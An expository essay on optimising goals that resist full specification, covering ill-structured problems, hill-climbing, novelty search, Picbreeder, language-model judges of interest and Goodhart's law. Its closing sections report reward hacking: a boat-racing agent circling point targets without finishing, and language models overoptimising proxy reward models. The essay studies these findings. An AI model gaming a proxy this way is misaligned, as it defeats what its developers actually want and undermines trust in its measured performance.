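# Optimising for goals that cannot be fully written down: specification, tacit knowledge and taste

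## Problems that can be fully stated and problems that cannot

Optimisation is the search, among many possible answers, for one that does well by some measure. It is simplest when the measure can be written down in full, so that a person or a machine can score any answer. Many goals cannot be written down in full. People can recognise a good research question, a well-designed house or a good story without being able to state everything that makes it good. Psychologists, planners and computer scientists have studied the difference between these two kinds of problem since about 1960. It is directly relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers build many AI systems by having a computer raise a score.

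A programmer wants to make a company's payroll program run faster while it still passes a fixed set of tests. The programmer can tell whether any proposed change succeeds by running the tests and timing the program. A magazine editor, by contrast, wants a short story worth reading. The editor can judge a draft, and a colleague will often agree, but neither can give the writer a list of conditions that would guarantee a story worth reading.

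An *objective* is the stated quantity that a search or training process is meant to increase. For the payroll program, it is speed, provided the program passes the tests. A *proxy* is an objective that people use in place of what they want because they can measure it. For example, the share of readers who finish a story is a proxy for its worth. A *specification* is a written statement of what counts as success, complete or not. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks an answer mechanically, such as a suite of software tests or a program that checks mathematical proofs. A problem is *well-specified* if it has a test that determines whether or how far any proposed answer succeeds. It is *ill-structured* if its goal, its permitted moves or its test of success is undecided at the start.

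AI systems now take on both kinds of task. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can then write prose or computer code. *Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. The system produces an answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The payroll task provides such a score directly, but anyone training a model to write good stories has to get a score from somewhere else.

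### Open constraints

In his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called a problem well-defined if there is a systematic way to decide whether to accept a proposed solution. In one sense all such problems are trivial, because a machine could try every possibility until one passed. In practice there are far too many possibilities to try (Minsky estimated about 10^120 move choices for chess), so the difficulty lies in the search.

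Minsky also considered a weaker test, a comparator, which only picks the better of two attempts. A comparator defines no goal, since it never shows that an attempt is good enough. But if its choices are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, a machine can at least make progress and do the best it can in a given time, though it may still get stuck at an answer that no small change improves. An editor choosing between two drafts is a comparator, though perhaps not a perfectly consistent one.

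Minsky did not define the problems that fall outside the definition, and Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, took them up in 1964. As Öllinger and Goel explain in *Problem Solving* (2010), Reitman divided a problem into a starting state, a goal state and the operations that lead from one to the other. He considered a problem ill-structured to the extent that information about any of the three is missing. Their example is planning a meal for a guest, where the goal, a successful meal, is clear only in the broadest sense. The host does not know how hungry the guest will be, has not decided between three courses and four, and could cook, hire a caterer or ask everyone to bring a dish.

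Reitman's best-known case came from music. Around 1960 Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several melodic lines imitate one theme. Eamonn Bell describes the 150-page transcript in a talk, *On fugues and functionalism* (2020). The composer began with one main requirement, that the piece be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning one that is incompletely specified. More constraints appeared as the work went on. The composer tried a second melody with enlarged syncopation but dropped it at once because it repeated the theme too closely. That objection could not have existed before the composer settled on a theme. The composer also wanted the music to suit the piano in particular, which the original task had not stated. Short stories develop similarly. Once the writer has made the narrator a child of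 six, many words and facts become unavailable, and nobody could have listed them before the writing began.

Reitman had hoped to explain the composer's behaviour with the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that needs a test for the goal and a set of permitted operations before it can start. Important parts of the composer's work did not fit this format, so Reitman designed a different program, Argus, which could work on several things at once and interrupt itself. His close study of one composer writing one piece shows how constraints can arise during the work, but not how often they do.

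### Simon's architect and the "wicked" problem

Simon (1973) returned to the question nine years later in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* and drew a more optimistic conclusion. He treated "ill structured" as a residual category, like "UFO", which groups things only by what they are not. He listed six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent all the relevant states, moves and knowledge, that its picture of the outside world is accurate, and that all of this takes a practical amount of computation.

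Very few problems count as well-structured. In chess the "best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises a proxy, an approximate score. Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers". The payroll task, for example, is well-specified because somebody chose the tests and agreed to treat passing them as the whole of correctness. The company also wants the program to pay people correctly in cases the tests leave out, and a search that optimises hard for test results and speed alone may sacrifice this, which is the concern behind Goodhart's law.

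Simon illustrates how people solve ill-structured problems with an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. The architect then breaks the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. The architect remembers the requirements for each part while working on it. For the heating, these are that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and that winter nights may fall to −5. For a while, the architect has an ordinary, well-structured engineering problem with a clear test, even though the design as a whole is ill structured.

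Simon acknowledged that the method has drawbacks. A late decision can break a requirement that an earlier one had met, some requirements never come to mind, and an architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Still, he saw no reason to think that machines would need a new kind of process to work this way. They would need a large memory and a way to recall the right part of it at the right moment.

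Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, professors of design and of city planning at Berkeley, published a much less hopeful account in the same year, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted the "tame" problems of science with the "wicked" problems of social policy. A wicked problem has no definitive description, because any description favours one explanation of what has gone wrong, and with it one kind of remedy, which is what the parties are arguing about. No test shows when the work is finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure a policy against, and that talk of an "optimal" solution makes no sense without severe qualifications.

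In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) retells a case from Donald Schön's work that illustrates what they meant. Eight experts studied malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, and offered eight solutions. Nutritionists looked for the best diet at current food prices, while agronomists wanted more farmland and different crops. Public health specialists saw intestinal parasites as the cause and focused on water and sanitation. Economists blamed poverty and devised job training. Others observed that the fertile lowlands grew crops for export, and argued for redistributing land. Everyone agreed that the problem was urgent. But if one group had chosen the test of success, such as protein per household, that choice would have settled the argument in the group's favour before any work began.

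To some extent the two accounts answer different questions. Simon asked how a solver can begin work on a vague task, and his example of the architect is a fair answer. Rittel and Webber asked whose version of the task should count. The architect may fill in the missing requirements because the client has agreed to it, and Simon remarks that clients expect to supply fewer requirements the more distinguished the architect is. A city planner does not have the whole city's agreement to fill them in.

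Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, objects to Simon's argument because a blurred line between two kinds of problem does not show that they are the same kind. Simon left the crucial step of turning a vague brief into a solvable problem to a "noticing and evoking mechanism" that he barely described. That step depends on what designers remember and how they read the brief, so two architects with the same client may solve different problems. In Dorst's research with Nigel Cross, designers revised the problem and the solution together until the two fitted, rather than settling the problem first. Simon did concede that much of the effort goes into structuring the problem. But he and Newell had a good reply to the stronger charge that structuring is the only real work. If it were, they argued, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem.

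Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on design problems and puzzles. The detailed results cover three professional designers, one planning an automated post office, and two students solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit. The students reached 41% of their statements by deduction, compared with 1.3% for the designers. The designers decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as good. They also tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do, which someone solving a puzzle can't do without abandoning the puzzle.

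Öllinger and Goel later wrote that research since 1973 does not bear out Simon's claim. That seems too strong, at least based on this comparison, which has a small sample of five people and compares experts with undergraduates. The comparison does show that people behave very differently when they set the test themselves. But recordings of human designers cannot show whether a machine needs a different mechanism to do the same.

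### Four reasons a goal resists being written down

Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, call a problem ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open-textured (with no fixed boundary) or intractable, so that the solver has to recast it. This broad definition covers several obstacles, four of which are worth separating because a remedy for one may not help with another.

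Sometimes nobody has yet worked out the goal. Shaw describes a visit to a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room and had less control than expected. Experienced operators had been catching trouble early by noticing a new smell or a change in a sound while walking through the plant, and none of these signals reached the control room. The remedy in such cases is to investigate. Engineers can follow the operators, find out which signals matter and perhaps fit sensors for some of them. Similarly, an editor who looks back over a hundred rejected stories may find a fault common to many and add it to the magazine's guidelines. Investigation may not recover everything, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people always know more than they can tell.

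A goal can also be too long to write down, even when each requirement is easy to state. An architect will readily agree that the roof should not leak, and a writer that the heroine's name should not change by accident halfway through, but the list of such requirements has no practical end. Simon made the same point about building materials, with examples from wood and reinforced concrete to ice and camel hides. Further study adds little, since the requirements are already known. It works better to raise each requirement when it becomes relevant, as the architect does, or to collect examples of good and bad work from which a person or a model can generalise.

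Other goals depend on a context that keeps changing. Shaw describes an engineer named Binns, whose software helped to measure wafers in a semiconductor factory. When Binns changed some data that one component collected for its own internal use, other teams complained because they had come to rely on it without telling anyone. Even fixing a bug could cause damage if a team had already compensated for it. The requirements the software had to meet in practice had changed, although its written specification had not. Similarly, payroll tests go out of date when tax rules change, and a plot twist stops surprising readers after enough imitations. Somebody therefore has to own the specification for such a goal and revise it, and a model trained on last year's judgements will need new ones.

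The last obstacle is disagreement. One reader wants a plot and another wants good sentences, and each can explain the preference well. More research, a longer list or more frequent revision will not resolve this, just as another nutrition survey would not have settled the question of land in Cali. The readers need a way to decide, such as a negotiation, a vote, or an editor with the authority to choose. They can also keep both objectives and accept two kinds of magazine. Averaging their scores is also a decision about whose taste counts, and those who lose by it may reasonably object.

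### What a software requirement leaves out

Shaw argues that the difficulty of fully stating a problem affects software too, even though much software comes with tests. Two documents stand between a human need and a working program: a requirement, written in the language of the people who have the need, and a system specification, written in the language of the machine. The requirement is already a proxy for the need. Tests and proofs can show that the code matches the specification. It is harder to tell whether the specification faithfully renders the requirement, because that takes knowledge of both the people's world and the machine's, and much of that knowledge is unwritten.

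Shaw's clearest example comes from Nancy Leveson, who described it forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding a catalyst in response to temperature and pressure. The requirement for emergencies read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The system engineers understood "controlled variables" as quantities in the reactor, such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the catalyst valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve to add more catalyst. The program left the setting as it was, and the reactor overheated.

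This is a case of *ambiguity*, in which a stated goal has several readings that would rank outcomes differently. The two readings would have agreed on most days, which helps to explain how such a sentence gets through review. The program would have passed a test suite based on the programmers' reading. The missing knowledge was simple and undisputed, and one conversation between the two groups could have supplied it, but no one knew that the conversation was needed.

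Shaw expects language models to make this kind of failure more common. They learn from written records, in which unstated knowledge leaves only faint traces, and a user who goes straight from a request in English to running code skips the stage where someone might have compared the two readings. Shaw relies on cases rather than measurements, so she does not establish how much of the background a model can reconstruct from those traces. She proposes that people stop expecting specifications to be complete and attach a source and a degree of confidence to each stated property. An entry for a program's response time might list the required limit of 10 milliseconds, a benchmark result of 8 milliseconds, and an engineer's medium-confidence judgement that some interactions look risky.

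## How hill-climbing works, and when it reaches the goal

When a problem comes with a score, the simplest way to use it is *hill-climbing*: improving a candidate by small changes and keeping those that raise the score. A programmer who rewrites one function of the payroll program, reruns the tests and the timer, and undoes the edit if the program has slowed down is hill-climbing. The full procedure is short:

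1. Choose a starting candidate and score it.
2. Try each permitted small change and score the results, which are the candidate's *neighbours*.
3. If the best neighbour scores higher than the candidate, let it replace the candidate and return to step 2.
4. If no neighbour scores higher, stop.

Suppose that ten positions in a row have heights 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 3, 6, 9, 7 and 4, and that a climber can move one position at a time. A climber who starts at the first position goes from height 1 to 3 and then to 5, and stops there because both neighbours are lower. A climber who starts at the sixth position goes from height 3 to 6 and then to 9, the highest point in the row, and stops. The 5 is a *local optimum*, better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Half of the ten starting positions lead to it.

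Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on which changes the search permits. A climber who could also jump four positions would move from the 5 to the 6 and then to the 9. Similarly, there may be no one-line edit that speeds up the payroll program, even though replacing its whole method of sorting records would.

If a candidate is a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, the search does not have to try the neighbours one by one. It can calculate the slope of the score and step uphill:

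x_new = x + η · ∇f(x)

Here f is the score, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the score rises as each number in x increases. For example, the single hill f(x) = 9 − (x − 8)² has its peak at x = 8 and a slope of −2(x − 8) at any point. At x = 6 the slope is 4, so with η = 0.1 the search moves to 6.4, then to 6.72, closing a fifth of the remaining distance each time. With η = 1 it jumps back and forth between 6 and 10 forever. Developers train neural networks this way, adjusting up to billions of numbers at once, although they usually describe it as going downhill on an error.

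The gradient form of hill-climbing needs a score with a slope. A test suite that returns only "pass" or "fail" doesn't provide one, because its score is flat except where it jumps. Reinforcement learning can still work with such a score, but it learns nothing from a batch in which every answer fails.

### What a successful climb needs

A search has converged when it stops changing, so the climber stuck at height 5 has converged. Several other conditions must hold for a search to converge on a good answer.

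The score must be quick to compute, because a search may need it thousands of times. If a test takes one second, 20,000 attempts take less than six hours. An editor who spent an hour on each draft would need about ten working years. The score must also be accurate. If the payroll program's running time varies by 5% from one run to the next, a single timing cannot reveal a 1% improvement, and the programmer will keep some edits that only seemed faster by chance. Finally, the scoring standard must stay fixed, because an editor whose standards drift can approve revisions that lead back to an earlier draft.

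Intermediate scores must also show whether an attempt is getting closer to the goal. A four-digit combination lock has a perfect test of success, but every wrong combination fails in the same way, so hill-climbing can't work and a thief may need 10,000 tries. If the same lock also showed how many digits were correct, the thief could work out one digit at a time and would need at most 40 tries.

Finally, the search needs a way out of local optima. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section on local search, describes two main ways to use randomness. A *random restart* begins the search again from a random position. In the row of ten positions, where half the starts lead to the 9, five random starts would all miss it only about 3% of the time. A *random walk* mixes random steps with uphill ones. Simulated annealing, a more gradual version, accepts a drop of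 size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. To leave the 5, a climber has to accept a drop of 1 and then a drop of 2. The chances are about 37% and 14% at T = 1, and close to zero at T = 0.1.

Evolutionary algorithms instead keep a population of candidates, make altered copies of the better ones, and often protect unusual candidates from competition so that the whole population doesn't gather on one hill.

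### When the objective is correct but misleading

All these remedies still follow the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that for some problems, following the score is itself the obstacle. They use the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers further in. A score based on how close the fingers are to being free would correctly rate escape highest, but it would fall when the person made that first move.

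Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, call such an objective *deceptive*. They loosely define a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary search does not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Deception defined this way is just a name for the failure, so it cannot explain why the search fails. Their maze experiment explains this better, because the dead ends are visible on the map.

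In the experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot that can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm alters the network over many generations. The ordinary objective rewards a robot for finishing close to the goal, so a robot in a dead end beside the goal scores well, while one that has started along the correct route may score badly.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, rewards a robot for doing something that earlier robots have not done. They first have to decide what to record as a robot's behaviour, and for the maze they chose its final position. The algorithm then compares each new robot x with the k most similar robots in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries:

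ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Each μ is one of those similar robots, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. If k is 3 and the differences are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty score ρ is 3. The most novel robots produce the next generation, and any robot that scores above a set threshold joins the archive. The first robots to reach a dead end therefore score well, but later ones score very little once the archive holds several robots that finished there. This is a deliberate exception to the rule that a score should stay fixed.

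The researchers compared both methods with random selection and counted a run as successful if at least one robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

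On the medium maze, the usual objective worked but took about three times as many attempts as novelty search (56,334 on average, against 18,274). On the hard maze it was no better than chance. Novelty search also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its robots covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 when distance was rewarded. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forward, whereas novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, and a robot then has to stay upright to do anything new.

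Novelty search still checks every robot against the goal to determine when to stop, but it doesn't use the goal to guide the search, so "abandoning" the objective is a slight overstatement. Lehman and Stanley also warn against reading the results as proof that novelty search is better in general. It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary objective to tune its best results.

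### Picbreeder and the case against planning

Stanley's doubts about objectives began with a website for evolving pictures, described in *Picbreeder*. He built it with Secretan, Beato and colleagues for cases where a score is subjective or hard to write down. A visitor sees 15 images, each of which a small network generates from pixel coordinates. The visitor picks one, and the site shows 15 altered versions of it. Visitors can publish the results, and others can continue from them. Visitors typically clicked on whatever interested them most, according to Quanta Magazine (2019).

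In 2007 Stanley tried to breed more aliens from an alien face that another visitor had bred, and ended up with a car. "I was not trying to breed a car," he told the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2015). The result seemed to contradict everything he had learned about how people achieve things.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find Picbreeder images when given them as targets. They did 20 runs for each of six published images, rewarding resemblance to the target. The runs found a very simple pattern 14 times, a crescent 11 times and an eye once, but never found a warped pattern, a butterfly or a skull. Visitors had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, about 1,100 in all, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Each failed run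 went through 30,000 generations of 150 images, or 4.5 million images.

Stanley and Lehman generalised from such cases in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argued that ambitious achievements depend on earlier discoveries, or stepping stones, which almost never resemble what they lead to. A score for closeness to the final goal therefore rates these stepping stones low, and a search that follows the score discards them. People who keep whatever seems new or interesting will keep some of them without knowing what they are for. They concluded that anyone with a very ambitious goal should stop aiming at it and collect stepping stones instead. In slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Stanley summarised the conclusion as "You can only find things by not looking for them" and applied the same idea to natural evolution, technology and culture.

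The experiments support the claim about misleading scores well, but give much less support to the advice to stop aiming. The 74 generations count only the line of images that ended in a skull, not the lines that went elsewhere. Visitors published nearly 10,000 images, so it isn't surprising that some were striking. That is little evidence of anyone's chance of finding a particular image without looking for it, and Woolley and Stanley themselves call breeding the skull again from scratch "virtually impossible", even for a person. They answer that Picbreeder's real achievement was a steady supply of interesting pictures. That is a fair answer for a magazine editor, who needs good stories but no particular one, but it doesn't help someone who needs a payroll program or a treatment for one disease.

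The failure to recover the skull was also partly due to the search method. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that following the gradient in a network with a fixed layout recreates Picbreeder images well. The objective can therefore be reached, but the search method affects what kind of network produces the image. Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, compares two networks that both draw a skull. Changing a single connection in the network that visitors bred may open the mouth or close an eye, while the same kind of change in the gradient-trained network wrecks the picture. Woolley and Stanley had also found that similar pictures can come from different networks, as their successful crescents used 26 connections on average and the original used 7. The score measured only the picture, but an artist who wanted to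 develop it further would also have cared about the network.

Picbreeder's visitors did have a standard, since they chose the images they liked and some came with goals of their own. The site shows that people can search well when their taste replaces a target, but not that a machine can search well without either.

### Novelty has to be specified too

Novelty search does not entirely remove the need for taste, because somebody has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", and they used the robot's final position, which suits a task about reaching a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, successes on the hard maze fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. Robots on opposite sides of a wall could be indistinguishable by this measure, and the search lost promising ones.

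The measure did not have to be precise. Recording 200 points along each robot's route did no significant harm, and even a grid that divided the maze into only four regions usually led to a solution. But it had to distinguish between the behaviours that mattered, and choosing such a measure takes some knowledge of the task.

Novelty search also needs a limit on what counts as novel. With two outer walls removed, robots could keep earning novelty by wandering farther into empty space, and only 5 runs in 100 succeeded. Searching with the ordinary objective did no better, succeeding in 2 runs in 100. The walls had partly specified the task by limiting where the robots could go. For tasks without such walls, Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimal criterion, a requirement that every candidate must meet before its novelty counts.

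For short stories, the empty space is enormous, since even a page of random letters differs from everything the magazine has printed. The editor would have to require readable prose, and then decide whether a new narrator counts as a bigger difference than a new setting. This brings back part of the specification problem, though probably an easier part, since it is much simpler to say what makes a story readable than what makes it excellent. Lehman and Stanley concede that what remains is hard. A maze robot can go on for ever finishing in slightly different spots that are new but of no interest to a person watching.

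### Asking a language model what is interesting

People can recognise what is interesting but can't define it, so a model trained on a great deal of human writing might supply that judgement. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2023) tried this for choosing what an AI agent should practise next. A common rule favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids tasks that are far too hard, but it wastes practice on trivial variants, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Zhang and colleagues showed the language model GPT-3 what the agent could already do, along with some examples of good choices, and asked which tasks would be interesting to learn next. They then cut the weight of the tasks it classed as boring by a factor of 1,000.

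The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. The agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks with GPT-3's advice, 9 with the usual rule alone and 3 when it practised tasks at random. Including the boring tasks, the totals were 82, 55 and 4 respectively. In a grid world with instructions such as "go to a red ball", the agent learned 8 tasks with advice from GPT-4, 4 with the usual rule alone and 1 with random practice. In a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 invented the tasks itself, the agent learned 13, compared with 2 and 0 for the alternatives.

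The gains in training are real, but they are weak evidence that the models share human taste. The researchers had already decided which Crafter tasks were boring, and in the main test these were all repeats with a different number, which a one-line rule could have filtered out. But the method also beat the usual rule when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of interesting ones. In the kitchen, the competing methods drew random tasks of up to ten stages, most of them too hard, so the gap may reflect difficulty more than interest. Zhang and colleagues also expect any such judge to show faults once a search optimises against it, and propose correcting it with fresh human ratings.

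Maxence Faldor, Zhang and others extended the method in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), in which a model writes the code for whole new environments. A second check, also done by a model, compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive to decide whether it is interestingly different, much as a researcher searches the literature before publishing an idea.

Comparing such a judge with people takes more than one measurement, because a model could match the average person while missing all the disagreement between people. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) sets out several measurements for mathematics problems, including whether models and people give similar ratings, whether their ratings are spread in the same way, and whether they find a problem interesting for the same reasons. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compares both a language model's judgements and features that a computer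 can calculate with the theorems that mathematicians selected. It finds that the features partly supply what the model's judgement misses, and that the two complement each other.

Earle and colleagues ran the most direct test by replaying Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors. In each run of 2,000 sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that can interpret images, chose which pictures to breed, publish and continue from. It produced recognisable objects more often than random choice, and nearly as often as the human visitors. But its pictures were much less varied than theirs. On a measure of how widely the images spread in appearance, the human collection scored 0.681, the model's 0.614 and random choice 0.612. The model kept choosing similar images, including dozens of near-identical foxes. When it could remember ten earlier steps, it filled collections with the tops of soda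 cans, and fresh copies of the model gave these the maximum score. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and repeated itself more.

The two sets of pictures also reached a car by different routes. People went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model went from a chrome bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car, so most of its steps were already related to cars.

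Earle and colleagues then tried to imitate a crowd by giving the model up to 1,000 personalities. With ten, one that was looking for the red of terracotta clay published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000, the variety of the images' captions rose to 0.734, slightly above the human score of 0.730. But unreadable, mostly grey patterns made up 10 to 20% of the collection and helped raise the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both chosen the pictures and written the captions.

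## What optimisation does to the part of the goal left out

A search can fail to reach its objective, as most of the maze robots did when guided by closeness to the goal, but it can also succeed and leave people worse off because the objective was a proxy that omitted something they cared about. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about British monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people now group under the name.

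The *regressional* form comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Suppose that an editor ranks stories by one reader's marks, and that the stories' merit and the reader's errors are independent and follow bell curves. Counting both merit and marks from their averages:

expected merit = mark × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error))

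If merit and error vary equally, a story marked 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than the rest.

In the *extremal* form, the search leaves the region where the proxy works. Near the ground, for example, wind speed rises regularly with height. An engineer who keeps going higher to find windier positions will eventually leave the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and the pattern changes above it.

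The *causal* form arises when acting on a system changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. A planner may use measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there and make the measurements wrong.

The *adversarial* form needs a second party with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, people began breeding cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

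Simple noise, as in the first example, causes disappointment but no harm. A story with a higher mark is still better on average, so the editor should keep choosing the highest marks but expect the stories to be less good than their marks suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to deal with for that reason, and the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger. Simple noise therefore cannot explain why more optimisation can be worse than less.

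### Taking from what the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers one explanation. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses up some limited resource, such as money or hours, so they cannot all rise forever. Each also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot eventually raises the proxy as high as the resource allows.

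Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the robot would not yet have settled.

Suppose the writer of a short story has at most 12 units of effort to divide among clarity (c), accuracy (a) and voice (v). The story's true value is √c + √a + √v, so each quality adds value with diminishing returns. The proxy is √c + √a, because nobody has found a way to score voice.

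| Effort on c, a, v | Total effort | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The writer starts with 6 units of spare effort and can use them to improve clarity and accuracy without touching voice, so the proxy and the true value both rise by 2. At (4, 4, 4) the spare effort has run out, and any further gain in clarity or accuracy requires taking effort from voice. The true value falls slowly at first, because all three qualities are worth about the same at the margin, then faster as voice becomes scarce. Taking the last 0.2 units from voice adds only 0.04 to the proxy and lowers the true value by 0.41.

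This assumes a writer who wastes nothing. The robot in the general model is not bound by that assumption, and could ruin an omitted attribute at any time for a tiny gain in the proxy.

The final story is worse than the best one but still better than the first draft, 4.90 against 4.00. Voice cannot fall below zero, so losing it entirely removes only the 2 points it had contributed. With natural logarithms in place of the square roots, the true value would start at 1.39 and reach 4.16 at (4, 4, 4), but the logarithm of v falls without limit as v approaches zero. Once voice drops below about 0.11 units, the story is worse than the first draft, and at 0.001 units its value is about −3.3, even though the proxy has kept rising. Square roots suit a quality that people can do without, while logarithms suit one whose loss ruins everything else, as when a fast payroll program pays the wrong people.

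The main theorem generalises this difference. Optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to push value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result holds whichever attributes the person leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. A proxy made of any two of these eventually does more harm than good.

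The theorem describes the end of the process and does not show how soon the harm begins. Many real projects finish with slack left over, and a partial proxy may help them without doing any harm. The result is most worrying for a powerful search that runs for a long time, because it is the most likely to use up the slack.

Including every attribute would not remove the problem entirely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward once, but the agent then receives little for a long time. Waiting at the intermediate step can therefore give more reward on average, and an agent that maximises the proxy stays there. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for the points it collected in a boat-racing game. The boat circled targets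 that gave points and never finished the race.

### Overoptimisation curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. The scores came from reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

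The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to raise that score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers plotted the gold score against the distance the model had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Best-of-1,000 sampling, for instance, has a KL divergence of about 6. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

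best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score at d = 2 and has lost the whole gain by d = 4. For any α and β, the gain from best-of-n disappears at twice the distance of its peak, and the gain from reinforcement learning disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

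Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, held up better under optimisation. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it after extra words stop helping.

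These curves are an older result about small models. The researchers did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. The gold judge was also a model, so the experiment left out any difference between that judge and people. The experiment is good evidence for the general shape, a rise followed by a fall, but weak evidence about where a current system would peak.

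### Rare but enormous errors

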